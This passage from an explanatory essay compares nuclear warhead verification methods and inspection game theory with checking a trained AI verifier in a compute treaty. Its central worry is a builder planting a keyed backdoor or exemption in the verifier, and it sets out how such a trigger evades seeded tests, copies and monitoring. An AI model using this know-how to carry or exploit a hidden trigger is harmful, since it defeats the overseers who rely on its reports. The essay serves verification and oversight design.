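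The inspector can detect the Friday attack by setting the clock to the hour of the inspection. But if the host's switch were triggered by a long secret code, perhaps a pattern of pulses from a small radioactive source, random settings would almost certainly fail to trigger it, just as seeded test violations fail to trigger a keyed exemption. The method also needs a trustworthy first run, so it works for equipment that the inspector built and the host later handled, but it can't show that a device the host built was ever trustworthy.

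Inspectors often leave equipment in locked cabinets at civilian nuclear plants and rely on tags, seals and cameras to show whether anyone has opened the cabinets. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a determined state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. They expected it to be easier to trust because a chip that slow has little capacity for hidden functions, and because a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a weakness to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

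Their device uses the template method. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, sorts them into 12 energy bands and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in band i and Tᵢ is the count for the reference object. If the reference has 20,000 counts in a band and the new object 20,400, that band adds 8 to the total. The researchers set the limit for passing at 100, an arbitrary figure that treaty parties would have to negotiate. In 150 measurements each, the program clearly separated a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium nearby. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so a small team could read all of it.

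This design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Apple needed two new circuit boards, one with a ready-made high-voltage module and one with a chip that converts the detector's pulses into numbers. Manufacturers also still make the 6502, so the inspector has to establish that the chip is an old one, or at least one that matches the original design. Kütt and Glaser planned to use X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known design. That should reveal extra wiring, but Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the dopants, the trace elements added to its silicon. They added no components and kept the same layout, and even an electron microscope would have had difficulty finding the change.

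### Measurements that do not need trusted electronics

Information barriers make both certification and authentication difficult. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston avoid them with a protocol that never records the secret. They published it in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

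It uses *bubble detectors*, small containers of a liquid emulsion in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors have no electronics. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto an array of them. The resulting pattern of bubbles alone would be a kind of X-ray picture of the warhead, so the host privately exposes the detectors to the negative of that picture beforehand, and the two add up to a featureless image.

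Suppose the parties agree that each detector should end up with about 1,200 bubbles, the number it would collect with nothing in the way. An inch of steel stops 44% of these neutrons, so a detector behind it would collect about 670, and the host preloads it with 530. If someone has replaced the steel with aluminium, which stops only 27%, the detector collects about 880 and ends up with about 1,400. Chance variation is about 35 bubbles, so the 200 extra bubbles reveal the swap. If the object is genuine, every detector shows about 1,200, a number the inspector already knew.

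The host could cheat by preloading the detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host has one fake and one set of detectors that matches it, the inspector has a 50% chance of pairing the two. The chance that she does so in all five rounds is about 3%, and Glaser (2015) puts her confidence after five rounds at 95%.

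*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. An identical pattern produced a flat result within the expected variation. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one each caused a clear failure. Replacing a single steel cube with an aluminium one gave a weaker signal, which chance would produce about 1.3% of the time. In this version, the inspector also takes home some unused detectors to check their calibration.

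They calculated the odds that a host escapes detection when it presents one reference warhead and nine declared ones, all fakes. The host prepares one set of detectors for the reference and nine for the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of pairing the reference with its own set, in which case the host escapes. Otherwise, the host escapes at most 10% of the time, provided that each wrong pairing has no more than a 10% chance of passing. The host's total chance of escaping is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and further rounds reduce it.

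Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the protocol in September 2014, and Sandia researchers Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues published a review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the protocol's most valuable parts because it reduces the need to authenticate the equipment. But they objected that the protocol proves only that the objects are alike. If no reference warhead is known to be real, all the objects could be empty containers. The reference also has to be present at every inspection, under continuous guard.

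A second objection is that a failed test could reveal the design. If the neutron source never switched on, the detectors would show the preloaded negative. Even a slight misalignment could leak a little information each time. The inspector also can't ask to see the system reject a known fake, because the result would expose part of the negative. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that nobody can tell which count came from which position. Repetition is also slower than in cryptography, since each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

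*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a measurement that is encrypted physically, before the detector records it. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead, where each kind of atomic nucleus absorbs photons at its own particular energies. The beam then hits a foil containing the same materials in amounts known only to the host, and the detector measures what the foil gives off. A signal of 0.2 could come from 40% of the photons getting through the warhead and a foil response of 0.5, or from 25% getting through and a response of 0.8. The inspector can't tell which, but she can compare the signal with one from a reference warhead measured with the same foil.

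MIT News reports that in simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* describes a later test of the method on physical objects, and Engel and Danagoulian demonstrated a version that uses neutrons. In May 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* reported that an analogue barrier could distinguish highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. The barrier uses analogue circuits partly because nobody can completely inspect the tiny structures of a modern digital chip. All these methods compare the object with a reference, so they share the problem of finding a reference that the inspector trusts.

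### Which methods work for a trained verifier?

Nuclear inspectors may one day use machine-learned verifiers too. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes that a neural network evaluate the measurements while they remain encrypted. Encryption would address the host's fear of revealing warhead secrets, but one side would have to train the network, and the other would have to trust that it contained no undetectable backdoor.

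| Method | With a radiation detector | With a verifier that A trained |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides agree on a circuit diagram | They can agree on the code, data and random numbers, but nobody designs the weights |
| Opening randomly chosen units | Finds units that differ from the plans | Reveals nothing, because all copies are the same |
| Test sources | Find faults but miss a hidden switch | Seeded violations have the same limit |
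| Seals | A state can probably defeat them | A hash reveals any later change to the file |
| Simple components | A 6502 has a known plan | Works only if the rule is simple enough for a readable program |
| Last-minute choice by the inspector | Chooses which detectors go with which object | Chooses which passed cases to re-examine |

Random selection fails because the verifier is a file, and copies of a file are identical. If A delivers ten copies, the exemption is in all of them or in none, so B learns no more from opening three than from opening one. B could require A to train ten different verifiers and then choose one, but this would help only if B's experts could recognise a rigged model by inspecting it. Otherwise, A could rig all ten and succeed whichever one B chose.

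B also has nothing to compare the weights with. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 closely enough to reconstruct its complete circuit, and one project built a working replica from individual transistors. An inspector who found an extra transistor would know it didn't belong. No such plan exists for a trained network, and the nearest substitute is repeating the training exactly.

Copying a file costs almost nothing, so B can keep a copy permanently and let any number of experts examine it, while a detector that has been near a warhead may never leave the host's site. A hash is also far better than a seal at showing that the file hasn't changed since delivery, but it doesn't verify the computer that runs the file.

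### Each side brings its own computer

Arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust. Cankaya argues in a working draft that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and he advises against repeating the attempt with AI processors. In his design, the only parts that both countries have to trust contain no digital logic.

One example is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. Both sides can inspect it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the splitters should be easy to replace, so either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. Random selection works here because each splitter is a separate object with a simple design.

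The records that B selects go through splitters to at least three small groups of computers in a sealed area of A's data centre. One group belongs to A, one to B and one to a third party, and each has different hardware, software and suppliers. Each group checks the records, and nothing leaves the area unless their results agree. A's equipment then converts the outgoing message from light to an electrical signal and back, so B's computers can't hide data in the colour or timing of the light. Another splitter returns a copy of the converted message to B's computers, which can check that A hasn't changed it.

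For heavy calculations, such as rerunning part of a training job, a small computer that B trusts can pass the work to a fast one that B doesn't trust. The fast computer receives the inputs but not A's claimed result, so it can't simply return the expected answer. B's computers could leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a disagreement between the groups, so the parties would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

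Cankaya lists basic questions that are still open, including how to install and power the computers securely. The design also authenticates the calculation rather than the model. If all three groups run A's verifier on a marked record, they will all correctly calculate "no violation", so each side would have to bring its own verifier as well as its own computer.

The comparison then becomes less reliable. A hash or a repeated calculation has one right answer, so a disagreement points to a fault or cheating, but two honest verifiers can disagree about whether a document describes forbidden work. Since any disagreement blocks the result and starts an investigation, the system would produce many false alarms, as the any-alarm rule does.

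Cankaya's design has one advantage over warhead inspections. Once the host has dismantled a warhead, nobody can measure it again. But if A has to keep its records and B holds their hashes, B can choose old records and screen them with software that didn't exist when A wrote them. A would have to get its marked cases past the verifiers B builds later, as well as the one A supplied.

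## Does inspection still deter cheating if the inspector may be compromised?

B can deter A with a verifier that misses some violations, as long as A still expects to lose by cheating. How much inspection this takes is a question for game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can make only a limited number of checks on a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) works out what happens if the inspector can announce plans in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

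### Why both sides have to be unpredictable

Suppose A is about to run one large job and could keep it within the limit or not. B can pay for a thorough inspection, which always finds a violation if there is one. The payoffs are invented for illustration:

| | A complies | A violates |
|---|---|---|
| B inspects | A gets 0, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses 10 |
| B doesn't inspect | A gets 0, B loses 0 | A gains 1, B loses 20 |

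An inspection costs B 1. Even a violation that B catches costs it a good deal, because the agreement is then in trouble.

No fixed choice is stable here. If B always inspects, A complies. B can then save money by staying at home, which gives A a reason to violate, which gives B a reason to inspect again. Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side can profit by departing alone, and in this game the only one has both sides choosing at random. If B inspects with probability p, a violation brings A on average

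1 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 1 − 5p

This equals zero, the payoff for complying, when p is one fifth. If B inspected less often, A would always violate. If B inspected more often, A would never violate, and B would have no reason to keep inspecting. Similarly, A violates with the probability q that makes B's expected loss the same whether or not it inspects. That loss is (1 − q) + 10q if B inspects and 20q if it doesn't, so q is 1/11.

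So B inspects one job in five, A cheats on one job in 11, and B loses about 1.8 on average. Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, so if inspections cost B half as much, B would still inspect one job in five, but A would cheat on only one in 22.

### Announcing the rate

B can do much better by publicly committing to an inspection rate. If it commits to inspecting a random 21% of jobs, A loses 0.05 on average by violating, so A complies and B loses only 0.21, from the inspections. A is no worse off, as it averaged zero in the equilibrium too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that an inspector gains by committing even to the rate it would have used anyway, because the other side then has no reason to prefer violating. Only the inspector can use this advantage, since Maschler's model assumes that a party that has promised to obey the rules can't openly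 threaten to break them.

B's commitment to inspect has to be believable, because once A complies, every inspection finds nothing and B would save money by skipping it. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. A and B could use their coin-flipping protocol for this. B would announce the inspection rate, and the protocol would randomly choose what to inspect.

Pressure to cut inspections may come from B's own treasury. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, discusses a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. But inspectors are there to make people buy tickets, and if everybody did, they would collect no fines. In Avenhaus's model, checking one passenger in 20 is enough to make fare dodging unprofitable if the fine is 20 times the fare. A treaty that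 fixed the inspection rate would protect it from officials who judge inspections only by the violations found.

### Inspections that run out

In Dresher's game, A has several opportunities to cheat and sees every inspection as it happens. Suppose A can cheat in any one of 12 months, B has three inspections a year, and A still gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 4 if caught. B inspects a quarter of the months, which is more than the one in five that deterred A before. But A can wait until B has used all three inspections and then cheat in a remaining month.

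Von Stengel's formula gives A's average gain with n periods and m inspections as

C(n−1, m) / [C(n,0)·c^m + C(n,1)·c^(m−1) + … + C(n,m)]

where c is the loss if caught, measured against a gain of 1, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Here that is 165/740, or about 0.22, so cheating still pays. With a single inspection, B's best plan is to use it in each of the first 11 months with probability 1/16 and in December with probability 5/16, and A's average gain is 0.69.

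B avoids this problem if it re-examines stored records. A has to decide whether to cheat before B picks which records to inspect, and B can pick from a whole month at once, so A never sees B run out of inspections. If inspection can't wait, B can get the same effect by making a separate random draw for every job to decide whether to inspect it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty might fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, backed by a public randomising device.

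### The condition for deterrence

Real inspections miss things, so let p now be the overall probability that B detects a violation. Write g for what A gains if nobody notices and c for what it loses if B catches it. Violating brings A an average of g(1 − p) − cp and complying brings it zero, so violating doesn't pay if

p ≥ g / (g + c)

With g = 1 and c = 4, p has to reach 0.2. Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the probability of missing a violation. B needs a detection probability of 10% if A would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, and 50% if the loss equals the gain.

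Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences. Cankaya worried that a cheat could pass off a violation as a malfunction. If A expects to escape punishment this way half the times it is caught, and to keep what it gained, B has to detect 40% of violations to deter A as much as a 20% detection rate would if every detection were punished.

False alarms also raise the p needed to deter cheating, because they make complying less attractive. If a compliant A is falsely accused with probability α and each false accusation lowers its payoff by f, its expected payoff from complying is −fα instead of zero, and the condition becomes p ≥ (g + fα)/(g + c). With α = 50% and f = 1, the required p rises from 20% to 30%. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both players benefit from avoiding false alarms, so their interests aren't completely opposed.

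An inspector can usually catch more violations by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best by announcing the lowest false-alarm rate at which cheating brings no gain. A higher rate would lead to more accusations against honest parties with no added benefit.

### The builder knows whether it has a key

Suppose A's verifier catches 95% of violations, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has planted a keyed exemption. B's estimate of the chance that the verifier will report a violation by A is

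0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%

That is more than four times the 20% that deterrence requires, and B might conclude that the possible exemption hardly matters.

But A decides whether to cheat, and A knows whether it has a key. Without a key, A faces a 95% chance of detection and should comply, but with one its chance of detection is zero, so no penalty can deter it. Raising c from 4 to 1,000 lowers the detection probability needed to deter cheating to about 0.1%, which is still more than a key holder faces. The 85.5% figure reflects B's uncertainty about whether A has a key, so A would not use it to decide whether to cheat.

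B's 10% is also spread unevenly over the governments it might be dealing with, because a government that intends to cheat has far more reason to make a key than one that intends to comply. In the worst case, the verifier deters only governments that would have complied without it. Avenhaus describes a small-scale version of this problem in Munich, where fare checks fell short of the theory partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

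The verifier still deters everyone who lacks the key. If A's security service keeps the key to itself, a private company running a data centre in A faces the full 95%. So does a third country that uses the same verifier, because nobody can copy a signature from one line to another.

B can also make A doubt that the key works. For example, B could round off the meter readings before they reach the verifier, or replace the verifier with a copy trained on B's own lines. If A thinks there is a chance h that B has disabled the exemption without reducing the verifier's accuracy, A expects cheating to be detected with probability 0.95h, which reaches 20% when h is about 21%. B could therefore deter A by taking such a step in a random quarter of cases, as long as A believes that B does so and that it works.

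A mediocre verifier that B built can deter A better than an excellent one that A built and may have backdoored. If B's model catches 30% of violations and a single alarm is enough to start an inquiry, A faces at least a 30% chance of an inquiry when it commits a violation. This assumes that A can't tell which violations the model would miss. If A had a copy of the model, it could test its plans in advance and choose one that the model doesn't catch.

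### How many passed cases should B re-examine?

Re-examination doesn't depend on the verifier, because a trigger has no effect on someone who checks the job by another method. If B re-examines a share s of the passed cases and recognises a share r of the violations among them, it catches a marked violation with probability s × r. With r = 80%, B has to re-examine 25% of the passed cases to reach a required detection probability of 20%.

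The answer depends heavily on the penalty and on the quality of the second method. The table gives the share that B has to re-examine, rounded up:

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Method recognises 95% | Method recognises 80% | Method recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53% | 63% | 100% |
| 4 times | 22% | 25% | 40% |
| 9 times | 11% | 13% | 20% |
| 19 times | 6% | 7% | 10% |

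If a facility passes 10,000 jobs a month, 25% means 2,500 re-examinations, and A has to open a quarter of its records to someone. B can reduce this by concentrating on the cases where cheating would be most valuable, and Avenhaus reports that work on arms control supports doing so. Suppose a job slightly above the limit would gain A only 0.25, a huge one would gain it 4, and A would lose 4 if caught in either case. The condition then requires detection probabilities of about 6% and 50%, so B would re-examine about 7% of the small jobs and 63% of the large ones. A short program that both countries have read can sort log lines by size, but B would have to guess which documents matter most.

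### One violation or ten

If B can afford to re-examine only 5% of cases, each marked violation has a 4% chance of being caught. A single forbidden job then brings A an average of 0.8, so it cheats. But a forbidden project might take ten jobs, and the chance that B catches at least one of them is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Whether this deters A depends on when A receives the gain. If A gets nothing until all ten jobs are done, and the whole project is worth 1, then 34% is well above the required 20%, and six jobs would be enough to exceed 20%.

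If every job is worth 1 by itself, and A keeps its earlier gains when B catches a later job, then each job is a separate bet at 4% that favors A, and 5% is far too little however many jobs A runs. Von Stengel's model also assumes that A keeps its earlier gains. A would also try to pack its project into fewer, larger jobs, which is another reason to re-examine large ones more often.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

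The International Atomic Energy Agency has had to decide how much cheating matters and how likely its inspectors should be to detect it. Its glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency plans for a state taking this amount all at once or in small portions over a longer period. The equivalent for A and B would be the total undeclared computing A would need to gain something the agreement was meant to prevent.

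The agency's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels of detection probability when it plans how many items to check. It calculates the number of items as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in a group, D the smallest number that a state would have to falsify to obtain the target amount, and β the accepted chance of missing all of them. For B, with 10,000 passed lines, this gives:

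| Detection probability | Lines to check if A needs one marked line | Lines to check if A needs ten | Deters A if being caught costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 221 | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | 5,000 | 670 | As much as the gain |
| 90% | 9,000 | 2,057 | One ninth of the gain |

The formula assumes that a checker who picks a falsified item will recognise it. If B's method recognises only 80% of falsified items, the figures in the first row rise to 2,500 and 276. The last column comes from the deterrence condition, not from the agency, which calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that it should rise with the ability to detect. The agency keeps its false-alarm probability low, generally at about 1%.

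How soon the agency should notice missing material also depends on how quickly a state could turn that material into bomb components. The glossary estimates that a state with all the other parts ready would need seven to ten days if it started with plutonium metal, one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

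B also needs to inspect more if it discovers violations late. If B re-examines records only once a year, A may finish its project first and keep the gain even when caught. Violating then brings A an average of g − cp, and the probability of detection needed to deter A rises from g/(g + c) to g/c. With the same payoffs, that probability is 25% instead of 20%, and B has to re-examine 31% of cases instead of 25%. If the loss is smaller than the gain, late inspection cannot deter A even if B re-examines every case.

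### What a leak would cost the builder

A also has to keep the key secret for as long as the agreement matters, even if A never uses it. Very few people need to know about a change to a file, but using the exemption requires someone to steer the meter readings while the jobs run, and each such operation involves more people. A defector could reveal the scheme, a spy could copy the key, or B's experts could find the signature check with a method that doesn't exist yet.

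Suppose the chance of a leak is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. Adding the 4% chance from light re-examination gives A a 22% chance of exposure, which is just enough to deter it if late exposure is as bad for A as being caught at once. Late exposure is probably less harmful. If A loses only 2 from a late leak and keeps its gain of 1, it still gains about 0.45 on average by cheating.

Past cases differ in how long a possible compromise stayed hidden. The secret of who owned Crypto AG lasted 50 years. Researchers described the possible master key to Dual_EC_DRBG a year after the standard appeared. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such secrets come out, and any estimate from known cases would miss the secrets that never leaked.

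A could be harmed more if the key itself leaked than if others only learned that it exists. If both countries submit their logs to the same verifier, anyone who obtains the signing key can exempt B's jobs as well as A's, and A can't withdraw the key without admitting that it exists. A's own companies could also use the key against their government.

The agreement can make leaks more damaging to A. It could treat planting an exemption as a violation in itself, so that A has something to lose even if it never marks a line. Stored lines would add to the damage, because they could reveal past uses after a leak. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would make a leak more likely, though a government that badly wanted the exemption would carefully choose who knew about it.

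### Do governments calculate like this?

According to Avenhaus, officials and political scientists have often objected to game theorists' assumption that a state might break an agreement it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. This is a fair answer to the complaint about suspicion, but it doesn't show that governments weigh gains and losses as the model assumes.

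Some violators don't seem to be deterred by the risk of detection. Volkswagen kept improving its test-detecting software while a regulator was investigating. Within a government, the service that plants a backdoor may gain from it while the foreign ministry deals with the consequences if it is discovered. The leaders may also overrate their ability to keep a secret. Deterrence depends on how likely they think detection is, and their estimate may be far too high or too low.

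Payoffs also change. A study of verification published by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that verification can't be separated from the politics of national security, which can shift from détente to confrontation almost overnight. If a crisis raised A's gain from cheating from 1 to 4 and cut its loss if caught from 4 to 2, because the agreement was about to collapse anyway, the required detection probability would rise from 20% to 67%. B would have to re-examine 83% of cases instead of 25%.

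B doesn't know A's payoffs even when relations are calm, so it would be safer to set the inspection rate well above the calculated minimum. The agreement could also let B raise the rate when relations worsen, but A would then be least willing to open more of its records.
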